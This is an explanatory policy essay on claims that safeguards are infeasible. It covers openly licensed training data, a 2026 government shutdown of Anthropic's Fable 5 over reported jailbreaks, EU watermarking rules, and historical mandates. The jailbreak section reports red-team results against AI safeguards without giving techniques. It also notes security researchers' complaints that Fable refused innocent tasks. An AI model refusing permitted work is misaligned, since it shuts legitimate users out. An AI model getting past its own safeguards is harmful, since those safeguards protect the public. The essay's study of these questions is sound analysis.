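In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) trained models on text that was in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. This ruled out licences that forbid commercial use. Their 30 sources include research papers, court decisions, parliamentary debates, patents, wikis, question-and-answer sites, old books, computer code, and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. The raw collection was about 7.6 terabytes, and 1.8 terabytes remained after the team removed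 duplicates, unsuitable text and most of the code.

They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. The table compares them with models that other developers trained on unlicensed text. MMLU consists of exam-style questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and HumanEval measures how many programming problems a model solves at least once in ten attempts.

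| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| MPT-7B | 1 trillion | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| **Comma v0.1-1T** | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| **Comma v0.1-2T** | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
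| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

The Comma models did about as well overall as rivals with the same number of parameters and training tokens. They were better at exam questions and programming, and clearly worse at tasks about everyday scenes. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the collection has too few personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport, which people seldom publish under open licences.

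These results refute the claim that a model trained without unlicensed text can only be a curiosity. Comma v0.1-2T has a higher average score than the same-size version of Llama 2, a model that was widely used when OpenAI gave its evidence. The results do not refute OpenAI's statement about "today's leading AI models", whether "today" means 2023 or now. Qwen3 8B, an open model from 2025, averages 14 points more than the better Comma model and solves more than twice as many of the programming problems. Qwen3 8B was itself small, so the best models of the time were further ahead than the table shows.

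The table does not show how much of that gap comes from the licences. Qwen3 8B trained on 18 times as many tokens as the larger Comma run, and more training would have improved a Comma model too. A smaller experiment by the team isolates the effect of the data better. They trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections and averaged their scores on seven tests. The filtered Common Pile scored 40.8, more than three points above any earlier openly licensed collection. The Pile, a well-known collection that includes unlicensed text, scored 39.6. FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, scored 43.7, so at this small scale the open data did modestly worse than the best unlicensed data.

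The amount of text is a bigger problem. By the team's ratio of bytes to tokens, the filtered collection holds about 460 billion tokens, and Qwen3's training run used nearly 80 times as many. To reach one trillion tokens, the Comma training run had to go through many sources up to six times, and the two-trillion-token run went through some of them as many as 16 times. Repetition brings diminishing returns. The better defense of a modern version of OpenAI's claim is therefore that there is not enough open text to train a leading model, and the Common Pile gives that argument some support.

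It does not settle the matter, because open text is only part of what a developer could use with permission. The team kept mainly English text, and about half of the collection dates from 2020 or later, so the supply is growing quickly. Above all, a developer can buy licences. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. That is a serious cost, but a legislature can weigh it against the writers' interests. Nobody has tested the claim at the scale of a leading model, and the companies that could afford to do so have little reason to try.

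Using open licences does not remove every legal risk. Kandpal and colleagues admit that their dataset may contain some wrongly licensed text, and that a public-domain government report may quote a book that is still in copyright. Many of the licences also require anyone who reuses a work to credit its author. The team can do this when it shares the dataset, since each document carries its source. But if a court held that the licences also required credit to the authors whose work contributed to a model's answer, even a model trained entirely on open text would need attribution methods that do not yet work reliably.

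## Safeguards that no user can bypass

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get round its safeguards. In June 2026 other companies told the US government that they had jailbroken Anthropic's newest public model, and the government responded with an order that led Anthropic to shut the model off worldwide. Anthropic replied that nobody knew how to build a model that could not be jailbroken. The model came back less than three weeks later with stronger but still imperfect safeguards.

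### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, offered only to a few vetted organisations, is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, for the general public, is the same model with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that a detector screens the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. A blocked request usually goes to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

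On the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The models stayed up, and shortly after 5 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter put both models under export controls, so Anthropic needed a licence to supply them to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

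Accounts of what the government wanted differ. According to David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, officials asked Anthropic to fix this one bypass or withdraw the model, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sources close to Anthropic deny that it refused.

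In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an unnamed official complained more broadly that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. Every developer knows this about every model, so the complaint makes sense only if a model has to be jailbreak-proof before release. Axios mentioned making the models impossible to jailbreak as one way to end the dispute, but noted that this might not be achievable. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* likewise discussed "unhackable" models as something the government might insist on. The evidence that the government formally demanded perfection is therefore weak. This matters because Anthropic's claim of impossibility applies only to the broad demand, not the narrow one.

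### The government's reasons

Officials had a serious argument, because only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself had judged too dangerous to release. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if people can easily get past those safeguards, Fable could pose the kind of risk that would prompt a government to intervene if it came from another technology. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials believed the workaround gave access to the model's full hacking abilities.

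One official also told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could happen within a few weeks. That is a reason to delay a release even if the models have the best safeguards anyone can build.

The order is weak evidence of what the government thought was technically possible, because officials had other motives. The administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to an earlier version of Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing a threat, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. Officials also complained about the company's attitude.

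### Anthropic's four premises

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, argues that no developer has perfect resistance to jailbreaks and that narrow jailbreaks matter much less than universal ones. It also argues that weaker models could already do what the government had seen, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

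The evidence for the first premise is strong. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples, and that no model gets this boundary right in every case. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. AISI also got past Fable's final safeguards before launch. It got answers to single questions about attacks within a few hours, and after about two more days it got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though the model did not reliably complete long attacks.

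Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that, in a test of already known jailbreaks, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Access ended before the testers had finished, so 11 is a minimum. This is a large improvement, but known methods still worked on the best-defended of the three models on its first day.

None of this is a proof like the theorem about watermarks and determined attackers. Anthropic wrote only that it "suspect[s]" perfect resistance is not currently possible. The premise also assumes that the public has access to the model. A developer can prevent members of the public from jailbreaking a model by withholding it from them, as Anthropic had done with Mythos. So the premise implies that some jailbreaks of a public model will succeed, but not that releasing the model was acceptable.

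The second premise depends on how much a jailbreak unlocks. Anthropic's system card defines a jailbreak as task-specific if it gets the model to complete one particular hacking task, and universal if it unlocks most or all of them. An attacker with a task-specific jailbreak needs another for the next task, which takes time and skill. According to SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*, a public contest to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two task-specific jailbreaks and no universal one.

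However, some jailbreaks fall between these categories. AISI's jailbreak worked on questions about both finding and exploiting flaws, so it was broader than a single task, but Anthropic could still say that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

The best outside evidence on Amazon's jailbreak is Katie Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Moussouris, who runs a security company and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and concluded that it showed ordinary defensive work. Although Anthropic chose her, she gave a detailed account under her own name, while the officials who said the jailbreak unlocked everything were anonymous and gave no details. On the public evidence, Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as narrow is more convincing.

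Anthropic supported its third premise with its own tests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Haiku 4.5.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that other models were also good at finding flaws. The signatories know the field well, but Moussouris wrote that the colleagues who signed with her had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is weak evidence about this jailbreak.

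The comparison is also limited because Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already known or planted for the test. A weaker model's success on those flaws doesn't show what the same jailbreak would do on flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic may be right that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but a published test on harder flaws would have been much better evidence. An official told Axios that the government also ran tests, but didn't describe the results.

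The fourth premise follows easily if the standard is that no jailbreak may exist. Opus 4.8 stayed on sale even though 91 known jailbreaks worked on it. But an official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats, because they fell short of Mythos. The official said only models at that level or above would have to go through the government. That policy would have spared most releases and stopped the most advanced ones. Moussouris expected many rivals to reach Mythos's level within months, and by early July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold. Anthropic's claim about "all new model deployments" was exaggerated, though less so for the leading companies than for everyone else.

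### What settled the dispute

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged the first changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick's letter granting this permission cited "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

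The main fix was a new classifier, an AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware pointed out that it does this by recognising the request, and that the underlying model can still find the flaws. The 99% figure therefore applies to one technique and may not hold for others.

Even for that technique, blocking 99% of attempts may not stop an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic argues that the few responses that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and says that it monitors use of the model to catch people who are misusing it. Both points are reasonable, but a blocking rate does not measure how much an attacker gains or how quickly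 the company reacts.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, and security researchers had already complained at launch that Fable refused innocent tasks. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour in Amazon's report "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. She was right that defenders would be worse off, though if Anthropic's 99% figure is accurate, a filter can block the technique. In a later post, she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" for shutting defenders out.

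According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's paraphrase, and it is awkward for the government, which had found the old safeguards unacceptable. The official's account to Axios does support the claim that agencies tested the changes and gradually approved them.

Sacks's narrow demand thus proved feasible within three weeks, with some downsides for honest users. The government let Fable return even though the broader demand remained unmet.

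### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

If some jailbreaks are inevitable, a government needs to know how serious each one is, how much effort it takes, and how soon the developer can respond. Anthropic had set a rough standard for effort in its system card, where it said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI's testers got answers to single questions within hours and needed days for anything longer, so whether the safeguards met that standard depends on what counts as a breach. AISI warned against using its times to compare safeguards, because it had to adapt its methods during a short test. Anthropic also promised to have a team watch for reports around the clock and to take immediate countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks.

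In July Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Four scores add up to an overall level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it. CNAS had proposed a four-part scale on 26 June, four days before Anthropic first outlined its criteria.

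| What the scale measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the unlocked abilities are | Capability gain, compared with existing tools | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it works in long conversations and multi-step tasks | No separate score | Depth |
| How much work it takes to turn into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate score |
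| How easily others can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero for capability gain, and scoring stops there, at CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same rule, if Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, Amazon's jailbreak would start at CJS-0 however widely it worked. Under this scale, the June argument would have focused on the comparison with weaker models, which outsiders can repeat if they have the report.

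If jailbreaks are measured against existing tools, their scores will fall when several companies release equally capable models with weak safeguards, even though attackers gain more options. Lower scores make sense when deciding whether to withdraw one model, since attackers could switch to another, but a government also has to worry about the total danger. Who does the scoring also matters. CNAS wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and match the response to the risk, whereas Anthropic presented its scale mainly as a common language for developers and governments.

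Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal with CVSS, which security teams have used to score software flaws for two decades. Anthropic's later system card for Mythos 5.1 links to the draft, but this is little evidence that other developers have adopted it.

### Checking nationality

The export controls applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off Americans too. The company said that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

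This second claim of infeasibility was strong for Fable because it had a vast number of users. An internet address shows roughly where somebody is, as Yahoo! found in 2000, but a French citizen living in Chicago has an American internet address. Software can check passports, but many Americans don't have one, and no company could collect and check documents from all its users in an evening. The claim depended heavily on the deadline, since with several months to prepare, Anthropic could have offered Fable only to people who had proved their citizenship. The claim was also weaker for Mythos 5, whose few customers were organisations that Anthropic had already vetted. Those customers would still have had to separate their staff by nationality, as would Anthropic, because the order covered its foreign employees.

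The government seems to have been aware of the problem. An official told Axios that Amodei realised the order effectively meant taking the models offline and rang Lutnick that night, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

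## Laws that ask for what is technically feasible

Anthropic and the US government argued over Fable without a published standard for how well a model had to resist jailbreaks. A statute usually sets some standard in advance, and its wording can settle a dispute about feasibility before anyone runs a test. Suppose a law is meant to keep AI-generated pictures recognisable as such after a screenshot, and one company's watermark survives 80% of screenshots. Whether the company has broken the law depends on how the legislature worded the duty.

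### Four ways to word a duty

If a law requires a watermark to survive "as far as technically feasible", a company complies unless it could have done better. Any dispute is then about what current technology can achieve, and the best evidence against the company is a rival whose watermark survives 95% of the time at a similar cost. Laws differ on who has the burden of proof. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable" and makes an accused employer prove that doing more was not practicable. If a law does not mention the burden of proof, the authority usually has to prove the breach, which may mean proving that a better watermark was possible.

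A duty to take reasonable steps, like the one Australia placed on social media platforms, is about the company's conduct. A company can comply even if its safeguard often fails. It can also breach the duty while using the best available technology, for example by using it carelessly. To prove a breach, the regulator normally has to identify a step the company left out and explain why a reasonable company would have taken it.

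Under a fixed standard of 95%, the company with the 80% watermark is in breach, and the regulator only has to measure the survival rate. Infeasibility is no defence, although it may reduce the penalty. A company that thinks the standard is impossible to meet has to persuade the legislature to change it.

A technology-forcing rule sets a fixed standard that existing technology does not yet meet and a deadline for industry to meet it. Legislators may misjudge what industry can develop by then, so these rules often let companies apply for more time, under conditions that determine who has to prove what.

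One statute can use several of these wordings. The EU's AI Act now bans systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this. The same Act uses a feasibility clause for marking AI-generated content.

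### Article 50(2) of the AI Act

The marking duty requires providers to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable" as artificial. Their methods must also be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as is technically feasible. When judging feasibility, providers may consider the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

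Only the second part contains the feasibility clause, so on a plain reading, a provider can use it to defend a weak mark but not the lack of one. The clause also makes cost relevant, in addition to technical possibility. The words "generally acknowledged" help providers too, since a method that works in one laboratory may not yet count as the state of the art.

The EU's code of practice explains what the four qualities mean, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) summarises the final version. A solution is effective if people can understand the result of a check, and reliable if it makes few errors across different types and lengths of content. It is robust if it withstands both ordinary processing, such as cropping, and deliberate attacks. It is interoperable if people can check content from different companies without finding and trying each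 company's detector.

These definitions contain few numbers. The law firm PLMJ notes that the code has no quantitative measure of effectiveness. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, adds that no widely accepted benchmarks exist yet, so providers will at first rely on their own tests. This leaves a regulator who thinks a watermark is too weak with no agreed figure to compare it with.

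### The code through three drafts

Six independent experts wrote the code, with comments from companies, researchers, campaign groups and governments. The table shows how some of the measures for providers changed.

| Measure | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of marking | Several, number not given | At least two: signed metadata and a hidden watermark | The same two, but one is enough for plain text and for closed physical products |
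| Very short text | Left open | No watermark needed, length not given | No watermark needed under 200 tokens |
| Storing outputs or their fingerprints for later checks | Required where necessary | Optional | Optional |
| Detector for content without a mark | Required of model developers | Optional | Optional |
| Record of every editing step | Required where possible | Optional | Optional |
| Extra watermark that anyone can read | Not included | Required for audio, images and video | One of four ways to make detectors interoperable |

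In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) write that they made some measures voluntary because these went beyond what the AI Act requires. The changes are therefore not simply a list of things that industry had shown to be infeasible, and a measure that is optional in the code can still be feasible.

One abandoned measure did have a serious technical weakness. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) called for developers of open-weight models to build a watermark into the parameters during training. According to the draft's own glossary, the security of such a mark is "inherently limited" because the developer has to ship the key, at least implicitly, with the model. By March the code no longer included the measure and only encouraged developers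 to mark content at the level of the model.

The experts also changed how they treated cost. In December they had defined an effective solution partly as one that was cheap, worked in real time and preserved the quality of the content, so a provider could have argued that an expensive watermark was by definition not effective. The March draft defined effectiveness by whether people could use the results, and treated cost separately as an "operational constraint". It gave the example of live video, where the software has to insert the watermark in real time, so a provider has to match only the best real-time watermarks. The draft added that providers could not use such constraints to avoid marking altogether.

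The December draft of the code included a request for advice on very short texts, and the March draft exempted them without defining how short they had to be. The final code requires a watermark only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). A provider no longer has to prove that marking a 50-word reply is infeasible, and it cannot cite the difficulty of marking short texts to justify leaving a long essay unmarked. However, many social media posts and emails fall under the threshold, including some that people write to deceive.

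Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the EU code requires only a watermark for it. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains that a provider may restrict the detector to verified expert users because text watermarks are less reliable. OpenAI's and Anthropic's restricted text detectors may therefore comply with the code, although most readers cannot use them.

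The European Commission excluded some of the hardest cases from the marking duty. The December draft had asked for feasible ways to mark software code. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission's final guidelines of 20 July 2026 exclude source code, translations, short outputs and messages between machines. Companies therefore don't each have to prove that code is too predictable to watermark well, but a company that finds a good way to mark code also has no duty under Article 50(2) to use it.

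The interoperability requirement became stricter in the final code, which gives providers until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. DLA Piper notes that, apart from signed metadata, the relevant standards do not exist yet. Providers can offer a standard way for other software to query the detector, embed a public signpost to it, join a shared detection service, or use a comparable method. This is the closest the code comes to a technology-forcing rule, but it is a mild one because engineers already know how to build a signpost or a shared service.

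### Who has to prove that a mark is good enough

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gave systems already on the market a grace period until 2 December 2026. The four extra months addressed the objection that compliance was not yet feasible, while keeping a firm deadline. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies.

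The European Commission's list of 18 November had 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Only 103 of them signed the section on marking and detection. The rest signed only the section for organisations that publish AI-generated content, so the total overstates how many companies promised to build a watermark.

A signatory can point to the code's measures to show that it complies. A provider that prefers its own methods has to show that they are adequate, and the European Commission warns that different national authorities will assess this case by case. According to the Commission's answers to questions about signing, signatories have to accept a whole section, so a company cannot sign and leave out a single commitment it considers impossible.

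Law firms describe the benefit of signing the code differently. Wilson Sonsini calls it a "presumption of compliance", while DLA Piper stresses that following the code is expressly not conclusive evidence of compliance. The two descriptions are compatible if an authority can rebut the presumption. Reed Smith adds that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate in July. It also says that authorities may reduce a company's fine because the company followed the code.

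The burden of proof could easily decide a case. An image company that has not signed the code might use one very good watermark and no metadata, because platforms often strip metadata. It would have to show that its single layer works as well as the code's two. The March draft would have accepted independently verified benchmarks as proof, but without agreed benchmarks, the company may lose even though its watermark is excellent. A signatory with two mediocre layers would be safer. This gives companies a strong reason to sign, but it may also discourage them from trying something better.

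### Scanning encrypted messages in Britain

The British government used similar words about feasibility to calm a dispute over encrypted messages. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so the company carrying it cannot check it for images of child abuse. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom order a service to look for such material, including in private messages. The most likely method is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone compares pictures with a database of known abuse images before the user's pictures are encrypted.

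Before the law passed, Signal said it would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption, and WhatsApp said it would rather be blocked there. On 6 September 2023 Lord Parkinson, a minister, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was "technically feasible" and where the technology had been accredited as accurate enough. Some newspapers reported this as a retreat. The government replied that the bill had not changed, which was correct because it still contained the power to require scanning.

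The Act relies on accreditation. Ofcom advises on minimum standards of accuracy, the Secretary of State approves them, and Ofcom or someone it appoints accredits products that meet them. Before making an order, Ofcom must obtain a report from an independent expert and conclude that the order is necessary and proportionate. In Britain, then, the state has to establish that a suitable scanner exists before a company has to use one, whereas Article 50(2) requires a provider to act now and defend the quality of its mark.

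Ofcom's *Consultation* explains that the Act also lets the regulator order a company to develop technology for finding child abuse material. The Act requires the company's "best endeavours", so a company that tried hard and failed could still comply. This power could lead to new technology, and a company could not avoid such an order simply by saying that no accredited product was available.

Progress has been slow. Ofcom's annual report for 2025, sent to Parliament on 26 February 2026, describes preparatory work and a plan to advise the government on accuracy standards by April. On 8 May Ofcom published guidance on how it would use the power, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*. Using the power still requires approved standards and an accredited product. In November 2025 Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally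 Unworkable* said the government had admitted that the accredited technology did not yet exist. Index on Censorship campaigns against the power, but its description is consistent with Ofcom's account of its preparations.

Critics' main objection is that nobody can scan private messages and also keep them private from everyone except the sender and recipient, and an accuracy standard will not settle that. Companies can build scanners. Apple designed one for photographs in 2021 and abandoned it the next year under criticism from security researchers and privacy groups. FIPR (2026), a British think tank on information policy, told Ofcom that policymakers' wishes contain "essential contradictions" and recommended regulating for the desired outcomes instead of extending the use of accredited technologies. If the critics are right, a scanner could pass every accuracy test and still fail to do what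 ministers promised. Parliament would then have to choose between scanning messages and keeping them private, a choice that the words "technically feasible" had allowed it to postpone.

### The Clean Air Act of 1970

By contrast, the US Congress based its 1970 limits on car exhaust on what public health seemed to need, knowing that no car in production could meet them. The Clean Air Act amendments of that year required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year than 1970 models were allowed to. They also required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later.

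Carmakers said the schedule was impossible. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned in 1970 that the bill could stop car production after 1 January 1975. The main hope was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe whose metal coating helps turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Prototypes existed, but lead in petrol ruined them, and converters had to last 50,000 miles.

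The Act let a company apply for a one-year delay, on four conditions. The delay had to be essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare. The company had to have made every effort in good faith, so it could not get a delay merely by neglecting its research. It also had to establish that effective technology was not available in time, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences and other evidence must not have indicated otherwise.

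Five manufacturers applied, and in May 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), turned them down. Four of them challenged his decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the court agreed that the companies first had to show that the technology was unavailable. Their evidence was the Academy's report, which had found in early 1972 that the technology was not yet available, and their own test results. No car had been driven 50,000 miles and still met the standards.

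The EPA had reached its different answer by adjusting the companies' test results for improvements it expected by 1975, such as fuel with less lead. The court held that once the companies had made their case, the EPA had to show that its method of prediction was reliable, and that the agency had not explained its assumptions well enough. The companies therefore did not have to prove that every possible solution would fail.

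The court also compared the harm from the two possible mistakes. An unnecessary delay would make the air only slightly dirtier, because new cars were a small part of the traffic and would still have to meet earlier limits. Wrongly refusing a delay might force a major manufacturer to stop production, with heavy job losses. This comparison favoured a delay in 1973, but the same reasoning could favour refusing one for a safeguard whose absence might cause a disaster.

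The judges did not think a company could call the standard impossible just because its fastest cars would fail. They were inclined to agree with the EPA that the industry would satisfy the law if it could meet the general demand for cars, even with fewer models and engines to choose from. They wrote that "the driving preferences of hot rodders" should not outweigh clean air.

In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the delay but set interim limits, with stricter ones in California. Manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to most new American cars for the 1975 model year, and production continued. But the companies had been right about the full standards. Congress and the EPA postponed them several more times, and the original limits for unburnt fuel and carbon monoxide took effect only in 1980 and 1981. Congress relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides, and the original figure returned only in the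 1990s.

The case therefore supports the conclusions that the deadline was too early and that a law that required only the best existing technology would probably have produced converters much later, though advocates often cite one without the other. Article 50(2) cannot push companies in the same way, because a provider complies by matching the generally acknowledged state of the art. The code's December draft would have committed signatories to invest in better marking if they had the resources. By March, Bontcheva and colleagues only encouraged them to do so.

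### California's electric-car mandate

In 1990, twenty years after the Clean Air Act amendments, California tried to force a larger change. Its Air Resources Board ordered the seven largest carmakers in the state to make 2% of the cars they offered for sale there in 1998 emission-free, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery cars. General Motors had shown an electric prototype earlier that year, which encouraged the board to think the target was realistic.

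The board reviewed progress every two years, so carmakers could make their case before the deadline. In 1995 a panel of independent battery experts appointed by the board concluded that advanced batteries would not be ready for mass production by 1998. In March 1996 the board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10% target for 2003. In return, the carmakers agreed to supply a limited number of electric cars and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide.

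The board also loosened the 2003 target, letting companies meet much of it with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. A federal judge blocked the rules in 2002 after carmakers sued, and the board rewrote them again in 2003. General Motors built just over a thousand of its EV1 electric cars, leased them to drivers, and later took them back and crushed most of them.

A catalytic converter was an extra part in an otherwise ordinary car, and drivers hardly had to think about it. An electric car needed a much better battery, places to charge, and buyers willing to accept a short range. The first EV1 went less than 100 miles on a charge. Carmakers couldn't control how many people wanted an electric car, so even a company that made every effort might have missed a sales quota.

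Supporters of the mandate say it kept research on batteries and hybrids going, while critics object to the money spent on cars that few people could buy. Both may be right, since a rule can miss its target and still speed up the technology. Battery cars passed 10% of new-car sales in California in about 2022, nearly two decades after the original deadline.

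## How unequal information shapes claims of infeasibility

In most of these disputes, the company that called a safeguard infeasible also had the best evidence on whether it was. Such a claim gives a regulator some evidence, because a company would probably make it if it were true. But a company might also make it if the safeguard were possible but expensive, and the more likely a company is to do this, the less the regulator learns from the claim.

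### What the claim is worth as evidence

Suppose a regulator thinks a safeguard is equally likely to be truly infeasible or merely costly. If it is infeasible, there is a 95% chance that the company will say so. If it is merely costly, there is a 60% chance that the company will call it infeasible anyway. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the claim is true:

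(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

In 200 disputes like this, with the safeguard infeasible in 100 and feasible in the other 100, the regulator would hear the claim of infeasibility 155 times, and it would be true 95 times. Hearing the claim therefore raises the probability that the safeguard is infeasible only from 50% to 61%.

The table shows how the answer changes with the regulator's starting belief and with how often companies call a costly safeguard infeasible.

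| Belief before the claim | 10% of costly safeguards called infeasible | 60% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 28% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 61% | 50% |
| 80% | 97% | 86% | 80% |

In the last column, companies make the claim equally often whether or not it is true, so it doesn't change the regulator's belief. In the first column, the claim is strong evidence that the safeguard is infeasible. The first column is more likely to describe a company if outsiders can check its claims and it would suffer for being wrong.

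The 60% includes engineers who sincerely believe that a hard problem is impossible, and managers who say "infeasible" when they mean "not worth the money", so it does not measure dishonesty.

A company's admission that a safeguard is feasible is much more informative than a denial. If the same company does not call the safeguard infeasible, the chance that it is infeasible falls from 50% to 11%, because a company facing an impossible demand would almost certainly have objected.

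Repeated claims of infeasibility add evidence only if they are independent. If five companies had each studied the problem separately, their claims would raise the probability that the safeguard is infeasible to 91%. If all five are repeating their trade association's briefing, the probability should stay near 61%, because the regulator has effectively heard only one claim.

### Reasons to say no, or not to find out

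A company may also have good reason to avoid learning what it can do. Suppose that meeting today's rule costs it $50 million, and that $10 million of research would cut this to $20 million. Normally the research would pay for itself. But success would also show the regulator that a stricter rule is workable, and meeting that rule would cost another $40 million. The company would then pay $70 million in total, compared with $50 million without the research. If it skips the research, it can truthfully tell the regulator that it has no technology to meet a stricter rule.

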